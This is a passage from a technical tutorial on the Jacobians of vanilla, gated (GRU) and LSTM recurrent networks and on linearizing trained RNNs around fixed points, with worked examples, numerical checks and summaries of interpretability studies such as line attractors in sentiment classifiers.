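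### The vanilla RNN

The next hidden state is $\tanh(a)$ with $a = Wh + Ux + b$. A small change $dh$ changes $a$ by $W\,dh$, and tanh then multiplies each coordinate of this change by its own slope. With $D = \operatorname{diag}(1-\tanh^2(a))$, the Jacobians are

$$J^{\text{rec}} = DW, \qquad J^{\text{inp}} = DU.$$

Row $i$ of $DW$ contains the effect of each unit on the next value of unit $i$. If unit $i$ is saturated, the whole row is close to zero and the unit hardly responds to anything. Saturation does not shrink the unit's column, though, so changing a saturated unit can still affect the other units at full strength. In the three-unit toy network, the predicted effect of 19.8 was the product of the readout weight (10), the recurrent weight (2) and a slope of 0.99.

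The vanilla Jacobian $DW$ has no separate term that carries a unit's value forward, so a perturbation to a unit lasts only if the weights feed it back. A leaky RNN moves each unit only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its new value at each step. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives the leaky RNN's recurrent Jacobian, $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha DW$, before turning to gated networks. The term $(1-\alpha)I$ preserves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of every perturbation, whatever the weights are.

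### The GRU

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) replaces the constant $\alpha$ with an update gate $z$, which has a separate value for every unit and depends on the hidden state and the input. A reset gate $r$ scales the old state before it enters the candidate $q$, the proposed new value:

$$z = \sigma(W_z h + U_z x + b_z), \qquad r = \sigma(W_r h + U_r x + b_r),$$

$$q = \tanh(W_q(r \odot h) + U_q x + b_q), \qquad h(t+1) = (1-z)\odot h + z \odot q.$$

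In this convention, $z$ near 0 keeps the old state and $z$ near 1 overwrites it. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use the same convention, but Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, swap $z$ and $1-z$, as does the software library PyTorch. An "open" update gate can therefore mean opposite things in two papers. (PyTorch also applies the reset gate after multiplying by $W_q$, which changes the reset terms below.)

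Since $z$ and $q$ both depend on $h$, the product rule gives three terms:

$$dh(t+1) = (1-z)\odot dh + z \odot dq + (q-h)\odot dz.$$

The gates change by $dz = z\odot(1-z)\odot W_z\,dh$ and $dr = r\odot(1-r)\odot W_r\,dh$. The candidate changes by $dq = (1-q^2)\odot W_q(r\odot dh + h\odot dr)$. Substituting these, and writing $P = \operatorname{diag}(z\odot(1-q^2))$, yields

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{diag}(1-z)}_{\text{retention}} + \underbrace{P\,W_q \operatorname{diag}(r)}_{\text{candidate}} + \underbrace{P\,W_q \operatorname{diag}(h\odot r\odot(1-r))\,W_r}_{\text{through the reset gate}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{diag}((q-h)\odot z\odot(1-z))\,W_z}_{\text{through the update gate}}.$$

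For a change in the input, the same steps give

$$J^{\text{inp}} = P\,U_q + P\,W_q \operatorname{diag}(h\odot r\odot(1-r))\,U_r + \operatorname{diag}((q-h)\odot z\odot(1-z))\,U_z.$$

Every term of the input Jacobian contains the update gate $z$ as a factor. If a unit's gate is close to 0, inputs can barely change that unit, but an experimenter's edit to it persists. A single gate can therefore make a direction hard for inputs to change and, provided later outputs depend on the unit, make those outputs very sensitive to edits along that direction.

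The term through the update gate is proportional to $q-h$, the difference between the candidate and the present state. At a fixed point the two are equal, so the term vanishes, as Can and colleagues point out. Elsewhere it can matter a lot. Livi shows that if all units share a single gate, this term has rank one, so any change to the gate moves the next state along the same line, $q-h$. If each unit has its own gate, the rank can be higher.

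A GRU with one unit illustrates the size of each term. In this example, $h = 0.5$, $q = -0.5$, all three recurrent weights are 2, and the biases are chosen to give the gate values in the table. The slope is the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state.

| $z$ | $r$ | Retention | Candidate | Through reset gate | Through update gate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
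| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.36 | −0.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.04 | −0.50 | 0.75 |

With the update gate nearly closed, retention accounts for almost the whole slope. With both gates half open, where the sigmoid's slope is at its maximum of 1/4, the term through the update gate exactly cancels retention. This term is negative because a higher $h$ raises $z$, which moves the unit further towards the candidate on the other side of zero. If the candidate were $+0.5$ instead, the state would be a fixed point, this term would disappear, and the slope would be 1.06 instead of 0.56 with the same gate values. The gate values alone therefore don't determine how long a push will last.

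The bound of 1/4 also limits the terms that come from differentiating the gates. In a one-unit GRU, $q$ and $h$ both lie between −1 and 1, so they differ by less than 2. The term through the update gate is therefore smaller than half the size of its weight, which is a useful limit only if the weights are small.

Danieli and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs with about 7 billion parameters, using diagonal recurrent weight matrices so that the Jacobians would take less memory to store and less compute to multiply. Every term above is then diagonal in their GRU, so changing one unit's state never affects the other units in the same cell, and later layers mix information across units.

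### The LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state $c$ and the hidden output $h$. It has a forget gate $f$, an input gate $i$ and an output gate $o$:

$$f = \sigma(W_f h + U_f x + b_f), \quad i = \sigma(W_i h + U_i x + b_i), \quad o = \sigma(W_o h + U_o x + b_o),$$

$$q = \tanh(W_q h + U_q x + b_q), \qquad c(t+1) = f\odot c + i\odot q, \qquad h(t+1) = o\odot\tanh(c(t+1)).$$

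The hidden state of an LSTM with $n$ units therefore has $2n$ coordinates, although the readout usually depends on $h$ alone. To keep the Jacobian short, let $G$ be the matrix that turns a change in $h$ into a change in the next cell state:

$$G = \operatorname{diag}(c\odot f\odot(1-f))\,W_f + \operatorname{diag}(q\odot i\odot(1-i))\,W_i + \operatorname{diag}(i\odot(1-q^2))\,W_q.$$

Its three terms go through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. Let $m = o\odot(1-\tanh^2(c(t+1)))$, the slope from the new cell state to the new hidden output. With the coordinates in the order $(c,h)$, the recurrent Jacobian is

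$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} \operatorname{diag}(f) & G \\ \operatorname{diag}(m\odot f) & \operatorname{diag}(m)\,G + \operatorname{diag}(\tanh(c(t+1))\odot o\odot(1-o))\,W_o \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input Jacobian, replace each $W$ in the right-hand column with the corresponding $U$. That column, with its two blocks stacked, is $J^{\text{inp}}$.

The top left block contains only the forget gate because a partial derivative with respect to $c$ holds $h$ constant. The gates and the candidate depend on $h$ and $x$, so a change in $c$ alone affects the next cell state only through the product $f\odot c$. In an undisturbed run, $c$ and $h$ change together, but the lower blocks of the previous update's Jacobian already account for this. Editing $c$ during an update, before the network computes $h$ from it, changes both vectors and produces a different response. The block also changes if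 the LSTM has peepholes, which are connections from the cell state to the gates. In the variant that Danieli and colleagues use, which sets the input gate to $1-f$, the block gains the term $\operatorname{diag}((c-q)\odot f\odot(1-f))$ times the peephole weights.

Many analyses record only the hidden output $h$, partly because software makes this easy. PyTorch's LSTM layer returns $h$ at every step but the cell state $c$ only at the last one. However, $h$ is not a state in the sense defined at the start, because $h$ and the present input do not determine what comes next. If the output gate is closed, $h$ is near zero whatever $c$ contains. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote the LSTM with $h$ as its only state, so they had to express $c$ as a sum over the entire past.

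A one-unit LSTM shows how much an analysis of $h$ alone can miss. Let $c = 1$, $f = 0.9$, $i = o = 0.5$, $q = 0.2$ and all recurrent weights equal 0.5. The next cell state is $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ again, so with constant input this is a fixed point, with $h = 0.38$. The Jacobian is

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.31 \\ 0.19 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0.972 and 0.088. A push along the slower mode shrinks by a factor of $e$ in 35 steps. Someone who knew only the bottom right entry would expect a push on $h$ to shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its size in ten steps, whereas the full matrix gives 6%. A push on $c$ doesn't change the hidden output immediately, but it changes it by 19% of the push one step later and still by 16% after ten steps.

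Edits and ablations of $h$ alone can mislead for the same reason. Setting $h$ to zero for one step lowers the next hidden output only from 0.38 to 0.32, because the network rebuilds it from the cell state. Setting $c$ to zero leaves the current hidden output at 0.38 but lowers the next one to 0.05. Someone who ablated only $h$ might conclude that the unit's memory was unimportant. When Giulianelli and colleagues corrected an LSTM's verb agreement, they shifted both $h$ and $c$.

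The input and output gates also affect the larger eigenvalue. If the biases and the candidate change so that $c = 1$ remains a fixed point, lowering $f$ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces this eigenvalue to 0.88. With $f$ kept at 0.9, raising $i$ to 0.95 increases it to 1.02, and raising $o$ to 0.95 instead increases it to 1.03. In both of these cases, small pushes grow.

### Do the gates set the time scales?

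If retention were the only route, a push on an LSTM's cell state would shrink by a factor $f$ at every step, with a time constant of $-1/\ln f$. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) uses this formula with the average forget gate, cites evidence that it describes LSTMs well, and extends it to other gated networks, including GRUs. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021) cautions that gates might no longer represent the time scale when the recurrent weights are large. In the one-unit LSTM, weights of 0.5 are enough to make the formula inaccurate. It gives 9.5 steps, while the true time constant is 35, because it leaves out the loop from the cell state to the hidden output and back through $G$.

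A large network has too many such loops to follow one by one. To find out what each gate does before training, Can and colleagues used random matrix theory, which predicts the eigenvalues of large matrices from the statistics of their entries. They drew the weights of gate $k$ independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $a_k/\sqrt{n}$, so a larger $a_k$ makes the gate respond more strongly to the hidden state. The networks they studied received no input that changed over time.

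The simplest case is a GRU at $h = 0$ where the candidate is also zero. Both terms through the gates are then zero, so the Jacobian is $(1-z)I + zr\,W_q$. According to Can and colleagues, its eigenvalues fill a disc with centre $1-z$ and radius $zr\,a_q$, in the convention used here. With zero biases, both gates equal 0.5, so the centre is 0.5, the radius is $a_q/4$, and the state is stable for $a_q$ below 2.

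When the network is active, increasing $a_z$ makes a GRU's update gates behave like switches, and eigenvalues gather near 1, where modes change slowly. In the limit of very large $a_z$ with zero biases, half of the units keep their values, and half of the eigenvalues are exactly 1. The forget gate does the same in an LSTM, and it has less effect on the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue magnitude. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly control this radius, which grows roughly as the square root of $a_k$. The GRU's reset gate may have this effect because its term in the Jacobian contains the product of $W_q$ and $W_r$, so larger reset weights increase that term directly.

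However, gates do not produce slow modes at every initialization. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) shows the Jacobian of an untrained GRU. Its entries are only about 0.1, and the identity matrix approximates it poorly. Such a network retains little of a perturbation from one step to the next.

An earlier theory by Gilboa and colleagues described singular values, which measure how much a single step can amplify a small change in the network's state. The theory assumed that the network draws new weights at every step, and Can and colleagues warn that this assumption gives the wrong eigenvalues for a real recurrent network. Still, initial weights chosen with the theory let LSTMs learn to classify digits presented as long sequences, a task on which training from a standard initialization failed.

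Training changes the weights, so none of this establishes what a trained network's Jacobian looks like. In training results that Can and colleagues call very preliminary, GRUs that began with larger $a_z$ learned a task with long delays faster and more accurately. Livi computed exact Jacobians while gated networks learned to add numbers from a sequence, and compared the decay of the Jacobian products over time with the product of the gate values. With a gate for each unit, the Jacobian products decayed roughly as the gate product raised to a power between 0.45 and 0.49, and this power barely changed over 800 training iterations. However, this comparison doesn't test the time-constant formula, because his gate product multiplies the update rates, which correspond to $z$, while retention multiplies factors of $1-z$.

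*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) gives more direct evidence on trained networks. Livi trained networks of 256 units to output a weighted sum of inputs from 64 to 768 steps earlier. He used the gates and the optimizer's step sizes to estimate, for each unit, how fast the learning signal decays as it travels back in time. The total signal fell by a factor of $e$ every 20 steps in a network with a constant gate, and every 14 steps in a network with one learned gate shared by all units. In the GRU it fell much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. The GRU's units had a wide range of time constants, whereas most of the LSTM's units were fast and a few were slow.

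This contrast may come as much from the initial gate values as from the design of the two cells. Livi started the GRU with gates that retained about 95% of the state per step, but started the LSTM's forget gates at about 50%. By the simple formula, these correspond to time constants of 19.5 and 1.4 steps. He notes that other optimizers or initializations would generally give different results. His time constants also describe learning signals, not eigenvalues of the Jacobian, so they cannot replace computing it.

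### Checking a Jacobian

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives from the program that runs the network, so it follows whichever gate convention the program uses. Danieli and colleagues' software builds its Jacobians this way by default. However, automatic differentiation gives no warning if the state is chosen wrongly. Differentiating an LSTM's next $h$ with respect to $h$ alone returns only the bottom right block of its Jacobian.

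Finite differences provide an independent check. For a random direction $v$ of length 1, the product $J^{\text{rec}}v$ should agree with

$$\frac{F(h+\delta v,\,x) - F(h-\delta v,\,x)}{2\delta}.$$

For an LSTM, $h$ here stands for the whole pair $(c,h)$. The error from curvature scales as $\delta^2$ and the rounding error as $1/\delta$, so $\delta$ should be neither too large nor too small. In double precision, a $\delta$ of about $10^{-5}$ balances the two errors and usually gives around ten matching digits. In single precision, the best $\delta$ is near 0.005 and gives at most about four or five matching digits.

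This test should use states well away from any fixed point, because some mistakes don't change the Jacobian at a fixed point. In a GRU, the term through the update gate is zero there, so a formula that omits it still passes. In an LSTM, $c(t)$ and $c(t+1)$ are equal there, so a formula that uses $c(t+1)$ instead of $c(t)$ in $G$ also passes.

Numerical precision matters most for the slowest units. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so a forget gate stored in it can represent a time constant of about 256 steps or an infinite one, but nothing in between. It is therefore safer to recompute the gates in double precision from the stored weights before calculating eigenvalues close to 1.

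If a network is trained to imitate a system with known dynamics, its Jacobian can also be checked against that system. Özalp, Margazoglou and Magri (2023) trained LSTMs to forecast a chaotic equation that describes flame fronts from 32 of its 128 variables. They derived the LSTM's block Jacobian and used it over long runs to estimate how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. The networks closely reproduced the equation's first 29 growth rates, with an error of 3.7% or 0.2% in the largest, depending on the training method. This shows that a trained LSTM's derivatives can be accurate even though training fits only its outputs.

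Finally, the two halves of an LSTM's state have different scales. The hidden output always stays between −1 and 1, but the cell state can grow far beyond this range. A push of length 1 may therefore be tiny for $c$ and enormous for $h$. Measuring $c$ in units ten times as large changes the one-unit Jacobian to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.031 \\ 1.9 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are unchanged, but the maximum length of a push of length 1 after one step rises from 0.98 to 2.1. One remedy is to divide each half by its typical standard deviation over ordinary data before computing Gramians or singular values, then convert the resulting directions back to the network's units before editing the state.

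## What does linearizing around a fixed point reveal?

The Jacobians of a nonlinear network depend on the hidden state and the input, so they usually change at every step. But if the input is constant and the state is at a fixed point, the Jacobians stay constant too, and the linear theory applies with one $A$ and one $B$. Sussillo and Barak (2012) used this in *Opening the Black Box* to work out how trained RNNs perform their tasks, and researchers still follow their procedure.

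### Finding the fixed points

A network that runs with constant input until it stops moving ends at a stable fixed point, one to which nearby states return. This approach almost never finds saddles, near which displacements shrink in some directions and grow in others. Sussillo and Barak find both kinds by minimizing half the squared speed of the state. For a network with discrete steps, this is

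$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2,$$

which is zero only at a fixed point. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a constant input $x$, often zero.
2. Run the network on its task and collect hidden states that it visits.
3. Minimize $q$ starting from each of these states, because $q$ usually has many minima.
4. Keep the results with $q$ below a threshold and discard any that lie far from the visited states.
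5. Merge points that are almost identical.
6. Compute both Jacobians at each remaining point, then the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the recurrent one.

Studies differ in how widely they search for fixed points. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* used 10,000 starting states. Aitken and colleagues added random noise to the visited states to sample the region better. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used only six starting states for each of a network's two rhythms: the state corresponding to that rhythm's average activity and five small perturbations of it. Searching from six nearly identical states may find the nearest fixed point, but it can't rule out others.

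Thresholds differ even more. The rhythm study accepted points with $q$ below $10^{-10}$, while *JEDI* (2026) used $10^{-15}$ for a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some studies halve the squared displacement, others average it over the units, and others do neither. The study of contextual processing used a more meaningful criterion, requiring the displacement at a candidate point to be much smaller than the linear term $J^{\text{rec}}\Delta h$, the part of the expansion the analysis relies on.

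One of Sussillo and Barak's examples was a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. Brief input pulses set each bit to +1 or −1. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and two had four unstable directions each. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they increased the size of a pulse meant to flip one bit, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory.

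Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained on the same task tend to have the same arrangement of fixed points, even when their weights differ widely. But two networks with the same arrangement can still use different directions of the hidden state, so editing a network requires computing that network's own eigenvectors.

### Right and left eigenvectors

A right eigenvector $r$ of the recurrent Jacobian $J$ at a fixed point satisfies $Jr = \lambda r$, so a small displacement along $r$ stays along $r$ and is multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. If $|\lambda|$ is below 1, the displacement shrinks with a time constant of $\tau = -1/\ln|\lambda|$ steps, which is the earlier formula for a forget gate with $|\lambda|$ in place of $f$. This gives about 100 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$ and about 1,000 for 0.999, so a small error in an eigenvalue near 1 causes a large error in $\tau$. If $|\lambda|$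 is above 1, the displacement grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe displacements that rotate as they shrink or grow.

Most pushes are mixtures of several modes. To find how much of a push enters a given mode, we need the left eigenvector $\ell$, which satisfies $\ell^\top J = \lambda\,\ell^\top$. Suppose that $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, scaled so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$ for every mode $a$. Then the displacement $k$ steps after a push $v$ is

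$$J^k v = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top v).$$

The number $\ell_a^\top v$ is the amount of the push that enters mode $a$, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of it that remains after $k$ steps. For a slow mode, the selection vector $\ell_a$ determines which pushes cause a lasting change, and that change lies along $r_a$.

These two directions coincide if $J$ is normal but can otherwise be far apart. In the two-dimensional example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, the slower mode has $r = (1, 0)$ and $\ell = (1, 2.5)$, which are 68 degrees apart. A unit push on $h_2$ adds 2.5 units to the slower mode, while a unit push on $h_1$ adds 1. A push along the other right eigenvector, $(1, -0.4)$, adds nothing to it, although that eigenvector is only 22 degrees from $r$. The smallest push that produces a given lasting change is therefore along $\ell$.

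### When a slow mode affects the output

A change can last for a long time without affecting the output. To see when this happens, substitute the sum over modes into the observability Gramian:

$$v^\top W_o v = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\Bigl\lVert \sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(C r_a)(\ell_a^\top v)\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

The contribution of a single real mode, taken alone, is

$$\lVert C r_a\rVert^2\,(\ell_a^\top v)^2\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda_a^{2k}.$$

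Here $\lVert C r_a\rVert$ measures how strongly the readout responds to the mode, $\ell_a^\top v$ is how much of the push enters it, and the sum is larger for modes that last longer. If $C r_a = 0$, the product is zero no matter how slow the mode is.

To first order, a displacement along a right eigenvector $r_a$ stays along $r_a$. If it doesn't change the output now, it therefore can't change the output later, unlike a displacement along $h_2$ in the example. If the output in the example were $h_2$ instead of $h_1$, the slow mode would have no effect on the output at any horizon, and the output would depend only on the mode that halves at every step.

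The output energy evoked by a push includes cross terms between modes as well as each mode's own contribution. For the original output and an unlimited horizon, a unit push on $h_2$ evokes an energy of 32.9 through the slow mode alone and 8.3 through the fast mode alone. The cross terms subtract 22.7, which leaves the 18.5 computed earlier. If the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, the separate contributions and the cross terms can be huge and almost cancel, so it is safer to compute the Gramian directly from $J$ and use the modes only to interpret it.

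If the other modes decay, a slow mode that the readout responds to dominates the sum as $\lambda_1$ approaches 1 and the horizon grows. The Gramian is then approximately $(H+1)\lVert Cr_1\rVert^2\,\ell_1\ell_1^\top$, and its leading eigenvector approaches the direction of the selection vector. In the example, the slow eigenvalue is only 0.9, but the two directions are close. The most observable direction is 64 degrees from the $h_1$ axis, and the selection vector is 68 degrees from it.

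### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* measured most of these quantities in trained networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and update-gate RNNs, a simpler gated design, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and analysed the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 points per architecture where $q$, the squared displacement averaged over the units, was below $10^{-8}$. Other thresholds gave similar results.

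The fixed points lay along a curve near the states the networks visited, and the curve's main direction aligned with the readout weights. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while all the others decayed faster. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, after which the slowest mode retains 84% of a change and a mode with a time constant of 100 words retains 17%.

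The right eigenvector of the slowest mode pointed along the curve of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how strongly words drive this mode by computing $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}}x$ for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. The values were large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral ones. A word such as "amazing" therefore moves the state along the curve, where it stays until other words move it again. This arrangement, called an approximate line attractor, lets the network keep a running count of positive and negative words.

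All three factors in the Gramian are thus favourable for the slowest mode: the readout responds to it, sentiment words move the state along it, and it lasts. Because a classifier uses the output only after the last word, only the term for the number of words still to come matters, not the whole sum over the horizon. With 175 words to come, the squared factor $\lambda^{2k}$ is 0.70 for the slowest mode but 0.03 for a mode with a time constant of 100. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not compute Gramians or edit the state, so the effect of pushing the state along the selection vector remains a prediction.

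They tested the linear approximation on ordinary inputs. At each step, they predicted the LSTM's next state from the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point and compared it with the true next state. The error was around 10% of the length of the true state. These errors accumulated over many steps, so the trajectories diverged and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the drop in accuracy came from the approximation, not from a lack of expressive power in linear models.

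The 10% figure is the error relative to the size of the whole state, so it doesn't measure how accurately the Jacobians predict an intervention's effect. The change that one word or edit causes may be much smaller than the state, and the prediction of that change could be far less accurate. On the other hand, an intervention's effect is the difference between two runs, and any error common to both cancels.

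The line attractor only partly explains these networks. It can't account for words such as "not", which change the effect of later words. The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation and was 93.0% accurate, slightly below the 93.4% of a model that ignores word order. The LSTM reached 95.1%.

### More classes, more slow modes

Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to more than two classes and found that the number of slow modes depends on how many quantities the network must track. In networks that sort news articles into three topics, the approximate fixed points form a triangle. Two modes last about as long as a document, and both lie in the plane of the triangle. In artificial data with $N$ topics, the fixed points form an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, such as a tetrahedron for four topics.

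Three topics need only two dimensions because the softmax that converts the classifier's outputs into probabilities depends only on the differences between those outputs. A mode that raised all three outputs equally would satisfy $Cr \neq 0$ without changing any probability. $C$ should therefore contain differences between the readout vectors, so that the test finds only directions that affect the classification. When a text can have several labels at once, the overall level of evidence matters too, and Aitken and colleagues found that two independent labels produced a square of fixed points.

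Training networks to predict star ratings also produced a plane, with one dimension for sentiment and one for intensity, whether there were three or five possible ratings. Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, can reduce the number of dimensions.

Nearly all the modes that Aitken and colleagues found were stable, but this is not true of every text classifier. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) analysed RNNs that sort requests into seven intents and found both stable points and saddles with one or two unstable directions. Its successor, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), again reports both across several network configurations.

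### Selection vectors that depend on context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues introduced the term "selection vector" in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). They trained two monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Recordings from prefrontal cortex showed motion evidence in both contexts, along the same direction of population activity and only somewhat weaker when motion was irrelevant. The same was true of colour in one monkey, while the colour evidence in the other was ambiguous. These findings count against the explanation that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex.

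Mante and colleagues then trained an RNN on a similar task, with inputs for motion, colour and context. In each context, the network had an approximate line attractor along which it accumulated evidence for a choice. The line pointed in a similar direction in both contexts, but the selection vector changed so that it overlapped with the relevant input and was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant one. Both inputs moved the state, but only the relevant one left a lasting change along the line.

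A linear system with three coordinates can do the same. Let $h_1$ hold the choice, $h_2$ the motion evidence and $h_3$ the colour evidence, with the recurrent Jacobians

$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is $(1,0,0)$ in both contexts. The selection vector is $(1,2,0)$ in the motion context and $(1,0,2)$ in the colour context. A unit of motion evidence in $h_2$ eventually moves the choice by 2 in the motion context and has no lasting effect on it in the colour context. A probe could read motion from $h_2$ equally well in both contexts, but editing $h_2$ would change the choice only in the motion context. The context can change a vanilla RNN's Jacobian $DW$ without changing the weights, because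 it moves units to steeper or flatter parts of their tanh, which changes $D$.

The lasting effect of an input, $\ell^\top J^{\text{inp}}x$, can depend on context through $J^{\text{inp}}$ too. If $u = J^{\text{inp}}x$ and the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the contexts, the difference between the effects is

$$\ell_1^\top u_1 - \ell_2^\top u_2 = \tfrac12(\ell_1-\ell_2)^\top(u_1+u_2) + \tfrac12(\ell_1+\ell_2)^\top(u_1-u_2).$$

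The first term comes from the change in the selection vector and the second from the change in the input's immediate effect. In a vanilla RNN, both Jacobians contain $D$, so a change of context usually affects both terms. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* derives the corresponding result in continuous time, where the same gain matrix appears in both derivatives.

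Brain recordings may not be enough to distinguish context-dependent recurrent dynamics from context-dependent inputs. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, linear models with either one fit the monkey data equally well. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* discusses the same ambiguity and uses RNNs to look for evidence that would resolve it. In an artificial network, both terms can be calculated from the Jacobians.

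A network can also have a separate line attractor for each query, as *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes in RNNs trained to judge causal relations. The left eigenvectors determine which inputs move the state towards "true". The line attractors cluster mainly by the cause the query asks about.

### The choice of input and fixed point

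A fixed point is defined for a particular constant input, and even a small change in that input can alter the linearization. For example, a vanilla RNN with one unit, $h(t+1) = \tanh(h(t) + x)$, has a fixed point at $h = 0$ when $x = 0$. The slope there is 1 and the time constant is infinite. When $x = 0.1$, the fixed point moves to $h = 0.61$, where the slope is 0.63 and the time constant is 2.1 steps.

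In the sentiment study, using the average word vector instead of zero made no difference, because the average was very close to zero. This won't hold for every network. A network whose inputs are one-hot vectors, for example, never receives a zero input, so the fixed points found with zero input may have little to do with its behaviour. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) had a similar problem because its agent never stands still, so it used the average of the agent's four possible actions as the constant input.

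If the input keeps changing, the fixed point moves. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. At each step, the recurrence has one stable fixed point, and the state follows these points one step behind. All eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, but the largest singular value is above 1, so some displacements grow before they decay. An untrained network also has a stable fixed point at every step, so stability alone is not evidence of learning.

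In a network with several fixed points, linearizing around each one reveals something different. At a stable point of the three-bit memory network, every small push eventually fades, so the linear analysis predicts no permanent effect in any direction, even though a large enough push flips a bit permanently. Linearizing around the nearby saddle $h^*$ helps predict these flips. To first order, the left eigenvector $\ell$ of the saddle's unstable mode is perpendicular to the boundary between the two memories, so the sign of $\ell^\top(h-h^*)$ predicts on which side of the saddle a nearby state will end up.

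Whether an eigenvalue close to 1 is desirable depends on how the network stores information. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained RNNs on working-memory tasks with connectivity constraints derived from human brain scans. Networks whose constraints reflected a stronger division between sensory and association areas had smaller maximum eigenvalues during the memory delay, which Abulikemu and colleagues interpret as greater stability. Smaller eigenvalues help if each memory is a separate stable point, because disturbances fade faster, but an eigenvalue well below 1 erases a memory stored as a position along a line.

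### Treating slow points as fixed

Many of the "fixed points" in these studies are really slow points. At a slow point, the expansion contains a constant drift $d = F(h^*,x) - h^*$:

$$\Delta h(t+1) \approx J\,\Delta h(t) + d.$$

The drift has no direct effect on the prediction for an intervention, because it is the same in the altered and unaltered runs and cancels in their difference. But it can carry both runs to where the Jacobian is different. If the average squared displacement is just below $10^{-8}$ in a network with 256 units, the state moves by about 0.0016 per step, which could add up to 0.28 over 175 words. A time constant of 1,000 words is therefore hard to take literally unless the drift is much smaller than the threshold allows or the Jacobian hardly changes along the way.

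The search can also produce a misleading eigenvalue. At a local minimum of $q$, the gradient $(J-I)^\top d$ is zero, so if $d$ is not zero, $J$ must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The corresponding mode then has an infinite time constant because of how the search selected the point, whether or not the network uses that mode as a memory. This does not apply if the search stopped before reaching a minimum because $q$ had fallen below the threshold.

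Such a local minimum can still shape the dynamics. Sussillo and Barak describe "ghosts", which remain after two fixed points meet and disappear, and still slow passing trajectories. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) uses the term only for slow points that attract nearby states in every direction except the slow one. These ghosts funnel trajectories into a narrow channel, whereas other slow points can push trajectories away in some directions.

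Analyzing only exact fixed points can be worse than including slow points as well. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. They found only two fixed points, but also a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two modes that hardly decayed. The state drifted noticeably along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds. In the navigation study, decoding accuracy for the agent's position began to fall after about 25 steps of settling, because further settling led to irrelevant fixed points.

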